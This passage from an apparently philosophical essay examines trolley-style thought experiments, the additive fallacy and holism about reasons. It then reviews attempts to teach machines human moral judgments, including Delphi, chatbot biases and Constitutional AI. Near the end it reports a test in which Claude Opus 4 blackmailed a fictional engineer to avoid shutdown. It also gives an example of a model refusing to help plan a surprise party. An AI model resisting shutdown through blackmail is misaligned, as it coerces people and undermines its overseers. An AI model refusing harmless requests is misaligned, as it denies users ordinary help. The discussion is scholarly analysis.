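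Belief in impartiality may also have less reliable origins than de Lazari-Radek and Singer hope. Singer suggests that we should be wary of our intuitions about abortion and euthanasia because many of us absorbed them from a Christian culture. But Christians also taught that all people matter equally in the eyes of God. Singer could reply that Mohist philosophers in China defended impartial concern centuries before Christianity, which is some evidence that people reached the idea independently. But many societies have also independently condemned killing an innocent person for the sake of others, and Singer does not think this shows that they were right.

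Some philosophers apply the evolutionary argument to all moral judgments. As Berker explains, Richard Joyce concludes that no moral judgments are justified, while Sharon Street concludes that none would be justified if moral truths were independent of our attitudes. Both rely on the idea that moral beliefs can help people survive without being true. Simple beliefs about numbers seem different. If someone sees three wolves enter a cave and two come out, believing that one is still inside helps him only because it is true. It is much less obvious that a belief in a duty to one's children must be true to help the children survive.

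So Singer needs an evolutionary argument that discredits our reaction to Footbridge but not our belief that suffering is bad. Such an argument is hard to find without relying on other moral judgments to decide which intuitions to keep. The narrower objection about personal force does not have this problem, because we can reject a verdict that depends on whether the agent used their own muscles even if we know nothing about how that reaction evolved.

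### Certainty and missing context

In "How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?" (2011), Jakob Elster discussed two objections to bizarre cases. One is that moral principles are meant to guide us in this world, so it doesn't matter what they imply about other worlds. The other is that our intuitions about bizarre cases are unreliable. He did not think either objection rules out such cases altogether.

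Whether the first objection works depends on what the principle claims. The principle that one ought *always* to do whatever saves the most lives covers Transplant, however unlikely it is that a surgeon could be sure of success and of never being found out. But someone who only recommends the principle to health ministers as a guide to spending their budgets can say that Transplant is irrelevant.

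The second objection is often about certainty. In Footbridge, we have to accept that the man's body will stop the trolley, that he won't fight back and that nothing else will save the five. Readers may not believe this. Greene and colleagues asked people what they would expect to happen in reality, and Berker notes that those who doubted that pushing the man would save the five were more likely to condemn it. But when the researchers adjusted for these expectations, the difference between Switch and Footbridge shrank by only about 10%. So disbelief seems to explain only a small part of the difference, although the adjustment covers only doubts people could report. It could not account for the habits that Allman and Woodward worry about, which may persist in someone who sincerely accepts every stipulation.

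Kathleen Wilkes raised a different objection in *Real People* (1988), a book about personal identity. Philosophers ask what we should say if people could split in two like amoebae. Wilkes replied that we have no idea what such a world would be like. We don't know, for example, whether both halves would still be married or whether either would owe the original's debts. If we can't say how people in that world would live, we haven't really described a possible situation, and our reaction to it is weak evidence.

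Footbridge is much closer to ordinary life than this, but philosophers leave out many of its details too. We don't know why the workmen are on the track, whether anyone warned them, or what the man is doing on the bridge. In a real case we could find out, but an imagined case has no facts beyond those the author gives, so each reader fills in the rest. Two people who seem to disagree about Footbridge may therefore be judging slightly different cases.

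### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one factor. If the verdict changes, they conclude that the factor matters. Shelly Kagan calls these contrast arguments, as *The Significance of Value Additivity* explains.

A famous imagined case comes from James Rachels's "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975). Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown. Smith killed a child and Jones only let one die, but Jones seems just as bad. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

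Now consider a pair that Foot described in a later paper. You are driving to save five people from a rising tide. In one version, you could stop to save someone else who is in danger, but then you would be too late for the five. In the other, someone is trapped on the only road, and you would have to drive over him to get there. Most people think that you may leave the first person to die but that you may not drive over the second. Together, the two pairs give these verdicts:

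| Reason for acting | Letting one person die | Killing one person |
|---|---|---|
| To inherit a fortune | terrible | just as terrible |
| To reach five people in time | permissible | wrong |

Suppose an act's badness is a simple sum of points, with some for the death, some for greed, and *k* more if the agent kills rather than lets die. Then moving from the left column to the right must add *k* in both rows. But the verdicts imply *k* is zero in the top row and greater than zero in the bottom one. Either one verdict is mistaken or the factors don't combine by simple addition.

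Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that philosophers who use contrast arguments tend to assume, without defending it, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If the assumption is false, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. Factors often interact like this outside ethics. A team of mediocre footballers who work well together can beat a team of brilliant ones who don't, so we can't work out how good a team is by adding up its players' ratings.

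Perhaps the factors interact because it takes a stronger reason to justify killing someone than to justify letting someone die. Saving five people is a strong enough reason for leaving one behind but not for driving over him. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so it doesn't matter that Smith would have needed a better one. Someone who thinks the factors simply add up could instead say that killing is slightly worse in the top row too, and that we overlook this because both men are so vile. Either way, Rachels's pair does not show by itself that killing is no worse than letting die.

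Singer's argument from the looping track has the same weakness. Even if the bystander may use the workman's body there, it does not follow that using someone's body makes no difference in Footbridge. It may matter only when the agent creates a new threat rather than redirecting an existing one. This exception would need independent support, since people could invent it just to fit their verdicts. But we can't safely assume that a factor must matter everywhere or nowhere.

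### Reasons that depend on the case

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. On his view, called holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I find out that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you. Similarly, people's enjoyment of an activity usually makes it better, but a torturer's enjoyment makes what he does worse.

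In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a puzzling example from Parfit. In one world, everyone is very well off. A second world also contains some extra people whose lives are worth living but not as good, so it has an inequality that the first lacks. Parfit said that this inequality was a bad feature but did not make the outcome worse, because it arose only through the addition of extra people. If the same inequality had arisen because some people had robbed others, it presumably would have made the outcome worse.

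Holism is one of the main arguments for particularism, the view that good moral judgment does not depend on general principles. It also makes it harder to learn about real decisions from simple imagined ones. Even if we are right that a fact about consent settles what the surgeon may do in Transplant, the same fact might count differently in a real hospital, where many other facts are present.

One answer to Dancy is to describe the reason more fully. Perhaps my reason to return the book was that I borrowed it from someone entitled to have it back. When I discover the theft, that reason disappears, but its weight hasn't changed. A particularist will look for an exception to the fuller description too, and may well find one. We could still learn from cases. A doctor knows that some patients react badly to penicillin, but she doesn't treat every new patient as if she had never prescribed it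 before. She asks whether this patient differs from the others in a way that might matter.

### Cases as controlled experiments

Kamm, whose books contain many invented cases, defends them on the grounds that real cases contain too many factors. To find out whether one factor matters, we need cases where nothing else could explain the difference in our verdicts. She compares her own verdicts on pairs of cases that differ in one respect, looks for a principle that would explain them, and tests it on new cases. Because she does not think it is enough for a principle to fit the verdicts, she then asks whether it expresses something of real moral importance, such as the idea that people are not there for others to use.

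Jeff McMahan defends imagined cases in a similar way. When we discuss a real war, for example, our verdicts may depend on which side we support or on facts that nobody has established. With two imaginary countries, we can specify who attacked whom and change one thing at a time. On this view, the features that Wilkes complained about make the cases useful, just as pumping out the air is useful in an experiment with falling objects.

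The comparison is helpful, but it fails in two ways. First, a physicist can remove the air, whereas a philosopher can only tell readers to ignore something. The second difference relates to Kagan's point. Measuring how things fall in a vacuum helps us predict how they fall in air because we know how to combine gravity with air resistance. We have no such rule for combining moral factors, so a result from a very simplified case may not hold in a complex one.

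Experimenters who suspect that two drugs interact test each drug alone, both together and neither. Philosophers can do the same by filling in all four cells of a table like the one above, and then adding more factors. Kamm's method allows for interactions, since her principle of contextual interaction is that a factor can matter in one context and not in another. But a table with ten factors, each either present or absent, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and few of us would trust our reactions to that many cases.

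### What the critics leave standing

These objections challenge different parts of the method. The argument about personal force counts against verdicts that change when someone pulls a lever instead of pushing a person. Singer wants to discard far more. In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, he calls the view that we must test moral theories against our intuitions "evidently erroneous". But he also relies on the intuition that one death is less bad than five, so he rejects a large class of intuitions, not all of them, and he has trouble saying which ones belong to it.

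Kagan's additive fallacy and Dancy's holism count against generalising from a factor's role in one case to its role in every case. Someone who accepts both could still be certain that the surgeon in Transplant may not operate, and could use this verdict to refute the principle of always saving the most lives, because one exception refutes a principle about every case. But she could not conclude from the verdict that killing is always worse than letting die. Refuting principles by this method is therefore much easier than finding true ones.

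In "Thinking about Cases" (2001), Kagan said that anyone who argues from cases needs an account of when intuitions about them go wrong, and he thought that philosophers had not provided a good one. We trust our eyes partly because we know a good deal about when they mislead us, such as in fog or when a stick is half under water. The lack of a similar account for case intuitions threatens the method itself. Everyone who uses the method has to reject some of these intuitions, since people's intuitions conflict and no plausible theory fits them all. Without such an account, a philosopher who keeps the verdict on Transplant but gives up the one on the looping track may just be keeping whatever suits her theory.

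Huemer's rules and Greene's test for unfamiliar problems are incomplete attempts at such an account, but they give some guidance. Ignoring every intuition about cases until the account is complete would be too strict, since people relied on their eyes long before they could explain mirages. The demand for an account also applies to intuitions about general principles. A utilitarian who uses it to dismiss the verdict on Transplant should be able to say when intuitions like "five deaths are worse than one" go wrong, and why they don't go wrong here.

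## Learning human moral judgments from verdicts on cases

Researchers who want a machine to learn human morality usually start by collecting people's verdicts on cases. They need an account of when those verdicts go wrong as much as philosophers do, and they also have to decide what the machine is supposed to learn. There are three main candidates:

- The verdicts people give. A learner succeeds if it predicts what people will say about a case, even when they are biased or not paying attention.
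- The considerations that produce those verdicts. A learner succeeds if its verdicts depend on the same facts as people's verdicts do.
- The judgments people would keep after reflection. A learner succeeds if it agrees with what people would think after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and resolving conflicts among their own views.

In the village where everyone abhors interracial marriage, a machine that learned the villagers' verdicts would condemn the marriages they condemn. If it learned the considerations behind those verdicts, it would also condemn a marriage to someone of a race the villagers had never met. If it learned what they would think after reflection, it might approve of both kinds of marriage, because many villagers would change their minds once they found out that their beliefs about racial purity were false. Verdicts are by far the easiest of the three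 to collect, so they make up most of the available data.

### Rules that training cases cannot tell apart

Suppose a learner is trying to work out when it is wrong to use something that belongs to another person. On the permission rule, it is wrong if and only if the owner has not agreed. On the distress rule, it is wrong if and only if it will upset the owner. The learner sees people's verdicts on the first four cases below and then has to judge the fifth:

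| Case | People's verdict | Permission rule | Distress rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing a ladder that a neighbour offered you | fine | fine | fine |
| Sleeping in your sister's spare room at her invitation | fine | fine | fine |
| Eating a colleague's lunch, so that he goes hungry | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Driving off in a stranger's car | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Reading a friend's diary, which she will never discover | not given | wrong | fine |

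The rules agree on every training case, so the verdicts can't favour either. If people's verdicts match the true rule 90% of the time, the four verdicts have a probability of 0.9⁴ under both rules. A thousand more cases of the same kind wouldn't change the odds. A single verdict that reading the diary is wrong would favour the permission rule by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. Without that verdict, the learner will follow whichever rule was easier for it to learn, and its perfect score on the training cases won't show which one that was.

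One remedy is to look for cases on which the rules disagree, as philosophers do when they invent cases like Transplant, but somebody has to think of the rival rule first. Such cases are also uncommon in everyday life, because people are usually upset when someone uses their things without permission. Even the diary verdict would fit other rules, such as one against doing anything you would have to hide from the owner.

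### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn morality from verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released publicly in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe building and testing it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They took the idea from Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgments. They began with a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Delphi classifies a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", as good, bad or up to the individual, and adds a short comment such as "it's bad".

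The Norm Bank contains fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. About 1.5 million of its items come from Social Chemistry, a collection that contains 292,000 rules of thumb according to *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026). That is about five items per rule. For example, Jiang and colleagues took the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings and added a reversed version, that it is rude to do so, for Delphi to reject. They also turned statements into questions and varied the punctuation. These variations help a model handle different wordings, but they add no new evidence about what people think.

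Delphi was 92.8% accurate on 1,000 situations from the Norm Bank that it had not seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with them, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority view counted. This test is slightly generous, since a person can find an answer plausible that she would not give herself. With only 0.1% of the training examples, Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatic version of the test, compared with 93.2% after training on all of them. The underlying language model had presumably already learned a good deal from ordinary text about what people approve of.

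Jiang and colleagues also tested whether adding details to a case changed Delphi's verdict. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. In 259 such situations, adding context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's verdicts, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5% of them. This is better evidence than Delphi's overall accuracy that it had learned some of the considerations behind people's verdicts.

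Its mistakes were sometimes bizarre. Soon after the 2021 release, people got the public version to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, as Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts. It also classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept three conditions before asking anything.

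To measure bias more systematically, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When "have" was changed to "should have", it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore have reflected whether people can actually exercise these rights, rather than whether they should have them. This doesn't explain all of the rejections, because Delphi still rejected some statements that homeless people and North Koreans should have certain rights.

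Most of the annotators were educated white Americans, and Delphi's judgments were much less reliable for other cultures. It classified eating with your left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean. Greene's conditions for a well-trained intuition also apply to Delphi. The training cases must be representative, and the feedback must reflect the right values. Delphi met the first condition only for a limited range of American life, and the second only as far as its annotators judged well.

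The team tried two ways of correcting it. They first collected new judgments on 78,131 questions that visitors had asked the public version, many of them about race or gender. Training on these reduced the rejected rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They then built a hybrid system that works roughly as follows:

1. It rephrases the situation and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" contains both mass genocide and achieving a greater good.
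2. It gets Delphi's verdict on each version and each part.
3. It gets further verdicts from general moral rules, such as "do not kill".
4. It marks the verdicts that contradict one another, and works out which to reject so that the rest fit together as well as possible.

The hybrid did 3.7% better on difficult questions from the public website and 2% worse on the Norm Bank. Unlike the original Delphi, it also lets people see which verdicts it rejected. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that only the verdicts can change, while the rules stay as the researchers wrote them.

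### Whether an average verdict has authority

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticised the first version of Delphi on grounds that would apply even if it never made a mistake. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. At best, a system trained on verdicts tells us what the people who gave them would say about a new case.
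2. What most people would say can be wrong. In some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma.
3. So the system's answers have no moral authority of their own.
4. But an answer like "it's wrong" tells people what they ought not to do, whatever its builders intended.
5. So the system issues moral guidance without the authority to do so.

Jiang and colleagues accept most of this. They describe Delphi as a model of what its participants think, don't endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. The dispute is mainly about step 4, where Talat and colleagues seem to be right. Delphi gives moral verdicts such as "It's rude." It could instead have given answers like "Seventy per cent of American crowdworkers would call this rude," which is a report about crowdworkers, and a reader can ask why their opinion matters.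 This wording would not help, though, if another program used the answers to decide what to do and nobody read them.

Talat and colleagues also discuss a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. They say averaging worked because the ox had a weight that people could check, and that morality has no equivalent. Many philosophers who believe in moral facts would disagree. But even they should worry about averaging, because guesses about an ox can be too high or too low, while a prejudice that most people share pushes their verdicts in the same direction.

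Talat and colleagues think that people form and revise their ethical views by arguing with one another, and that nobody can argue with Delphi. They are right that Delphi can't defend its verdicts. Chatbots can now give reasons and respond to objections, so this complaint applies less directly to them. But it matters a great deal whether those reasons play any part in producing their verdicts.

### The verdicts of chatbots

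Chatbots learn about morality less directly than Delphi did. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune it to behave as they want, often by having raters compare its answers and training it to produce the kind the raters prefer. The raters are judging replies rather than the acts the replies discuss, so they might prefer a cautious reply to a bold one without thinking the bold course of action wrong.

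In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), several chatbots and a representative sample of 285 Americans judged 22 realistic dilemmas. The chatbots were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. But when a moral rule conflicted with weighing costs and benefits, the chatbots had a stronger preference than the people for doing nothing, known as omission bias.

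A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a chatbot might answer "no" when you ask whether you should tell your sister that her husband is cheating, and "no" again when you ask whether you should keep it from her, even though you can't follow both pieces of advice. The people did not have this bias. A third study used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes that the chatbots still showed both biases strongly while people did not.

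Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases. The chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had both, but the version without chatbot training had neither. Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, also had neither. The biases therefore probably came from chatbot training rather than from the text the model first learned from. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Cheung and colleagues warn that the intuitions of ordinary people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI." Their results support the narrower conclusion that people's views about how a chatbot should answer can be a bad guide to what people think is right.

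Trivial changes in wording can affect a language model's moral verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models answered differently when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models were unreliable because researchers had partly measured reactions to the format.

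Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, dealt with this problem by asking each question 60 times, ten for each combination of three wordings and two orders of the options. They gave 22 models up to 302 dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save his hostages. They then added a detail that spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, vividly described the victims' suffering, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as their family.

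Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. People shifted most when the victims were close to the decision-maker (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3), whereas explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models.

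A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to new details as they did. In the table, agreement is the share of dilemmas on which a model and the people surveyed both favoured breaking the rule, both favoured keeping it, or were both close to evenly split. The other columns give the rank correlation between changes in the model's answers and changes in people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

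| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Benefits made explicit | Vivid suffering | Close relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small model that agreed with people least, matched their reactions to vivid suffering best. With only 20 dilemmas, however, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, and most of these are below that, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Still, a model can match people's verdicts on a fixed list of cases for reasons that have little to do with theirs, as the diary example shows.

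Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether models contradict themselves. They asked each of three fairly small models three related questions about the same scenario from the standpoint of a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism. They then translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The share of pairs that conflicted ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the scenario and the theory.

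This figure may make the models look more inconsistent than they are. If one of three answers conflicts with the other two, two of the three pairs are contradictory, which gives a rate of 67%. The questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so a sensible utilitarian might answer them differently. The largest of the three models has 20 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading chatbots of 2026. But contradictory advice is a problem whatever the exact rate. When the chatbots in Cheung and colleagues' study answered "no" to opposite questions, at least one answer had to be wrong.

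### Reasons or only outputs

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues proposed testing language models for moral competence, which means giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, not just answers that people accept. Sauter and Schirmer explain that this requires testing how a model responds to the many factors that can bear on a moral decision. The test for whether a person's verdict compresses reasons also applies to models. A competent model should change its verdict when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the labels on the options change.

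Delphi gave sensible answers to situations that were not in its training data, so it can't just have stored the verdicts it was trained on. But it could have learned patterns in the words people use to describe bad behaviour, which often go with real reasons. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such patterns fail. A model may refuse to go along with a message about shooting immigrants but accept one that suggests donating a boat "for them to go home". Both messages are hostile to immigrants, but only the first contains an obviously violent word.

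Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by training small models on explanations as well as verdicts. For less obvious cases, the explanation covers what a message implies someone should do, what would result, which moral values are at stake, and why the message is acceptable or not. The trained models corrected objectionable messages better than models trained on the same data without explanations, including on kinds of test they had not been trained on.

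This is some evidence that they had learned more than a list of bad words. However, another language model wrote the explanations, and Chen and colleagues gave it the correct verdict before asking it for an explanation. Haidt's subjects do much the same when they look for reasons after condemning Julie and Mark. A model trained this way might learn to produce good explanations that have no influence on its verdicts. To find out, we would have to change the facts cited in an explanation and see whether the verdict changed too.

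The data may also contain fewer reasons than researchers hope. If annotators inherited a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, a machine can't recover that reasoning from their verdicts. With millions of verdicts, it might work out which facts their community responds to, but not whether the community has any good reason to respond to them.

Even a model with the right verdicts and reasons might not act on them. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) mentions a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. The model would very probably have condemned the blackmail if asked to judge a description of the case.

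### Reflective equilibrium for machines

Brophy thinks that AI developers already use something like wide reflective equilibrium without calling it that. They start with many human judgments, filter out bad ones, write general principles and test the results on difficult cases. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and developers then train it on the improved answers.

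According to Brophy, Constitutional AI differs from reflective equilibrium mainly in that it uses principles to correct the model's answers but doesn't revise the principles in light of those answers. Suppose one principle is never to help anyone deceive another person, and the model therefore refuses to help plan a surprise party. Developers could train it to interpret the principle less literally. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would also ask whether the principle was wrong, and might change it to forbid only deception that the other person would object to.

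This seems a good suggestion, but someone still has to decide which judgments to filter out and how much each principle should count. If developers leave these decisions to the model, they may end up with a very coherent version of the biases it began with, such as a preference for doing nothing.

Anthropic has since moved closer to what Brophy recommends. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks Claude to approach ethics without dogma, to remain uncertain between moral views, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. It also wants Claude to keep to widely shared norms in practice, and to treat any conclusion that seriously conflicts with them as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply regardless of other considerations.

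So the document gives firm, widely shared judgments great weight against clever arguments, though it doesn't specify exactly how much. This is sensible when someone may be trying to argue the model into doing harm. But a chatbot that followed the same policy in a slaveholding society would have been slow to help anyone free a slave, however good the argument. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting Claude reach unconventional conclusions in discussion while acting more cautiously.

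The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related concern in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Advanced AI systems will face questions on which people have no settled verdicts, so developers can't just train them on the right answers. He wants such systems to extend our concepts and values to new situations in ways that we would endorse on reflection, which they would need to be both able and disposed to do. But careful people may reflect well and still reach different conclusions, as Maya's dispute with Thomson about the looping track illustrates, and a system would then need a way to determine whose reflection to follow.

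Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, concentrated on improving the verdicts before anyone uses them. They proposed three steps:

1. Researchers collect moral intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might tell people that an issue is controversial, to make them less overconfident, or measure how sure people feel, to separate intuitions from guesses.
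2. Researchers look for the reasons behind the intuitions and discuss them with others, which should expose more mistakes.
3. Where conflicts remain between intuitions that are unbiased and have good reasons behind them, the public and its political representatives decide.

They call a conflict that remains a "reasonable intuition conflict". For example, some people want companies to get consent before sharing customers' data, while others think letting customers opt out is enough. The first group cares more about privacy and the second about the freedom to make deals, and neither has necessarily made a mistake.

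The first step may be harder than Cecchini and colleagues suggest. Asking people to reflect did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, and selecting confident intuitions won't exclude the villager. The proposal also requires both sides of a reasonable conflict to be "provably unbiased", but nobody knows how to prove that a moral intuition is unbiased, so researchers would probably have to settle for excluding people who show particular known biases.

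### Disagreement and legitimacy

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued in 2025 that the main ways of giving AI systems values all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement: collecting verdicts from crowds, training on people's preferences between answers, and Constitutional AI. They think people affected by a system's morally controversial decision should have a good reason to accept it, which could be either evidence that the decision is right or the fact that a fair political process produced it. They argue that none of the three methods supplies either kind of reason.

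Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care, and it picks the younger one, although the older one has waited longer. The older patient's daughter thinks this is unjust. If she knows that many informed and thoughtful people share her view, learning that most crowdworkers would agree with the decision gives her little reason to change her mind. She also didn't vote for the crowdworkers or the company that wrote the constitution.

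One could reply that the crowd's verdict is still some evidence, just as other people's intuitions are. But it is weak evidence on a question that has long divided careful people, especially if the crowdworkers come from similar backgrounds. Schuster and Kilov's objection is much weaker when the system refuses to help someone torture a child, because hardly anyone reasonably disagrees with the refusal.

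Leaving the remaining conflicts to politics, as Cecchini and colleagues propose, would help with legitimacy. If the daughter's parliament had debated and approved the hospital's policy, she could accept the decision as legitimate while still thinking it wrong. Such approval is harder to arrange for a chatbot that answers people in countries with very different laws and customs. When the chatbot only gives advice, it can explain the main views and leave the choice to the person asking. The hospital's system can't do that because it has to give the bed to one of the two patients.
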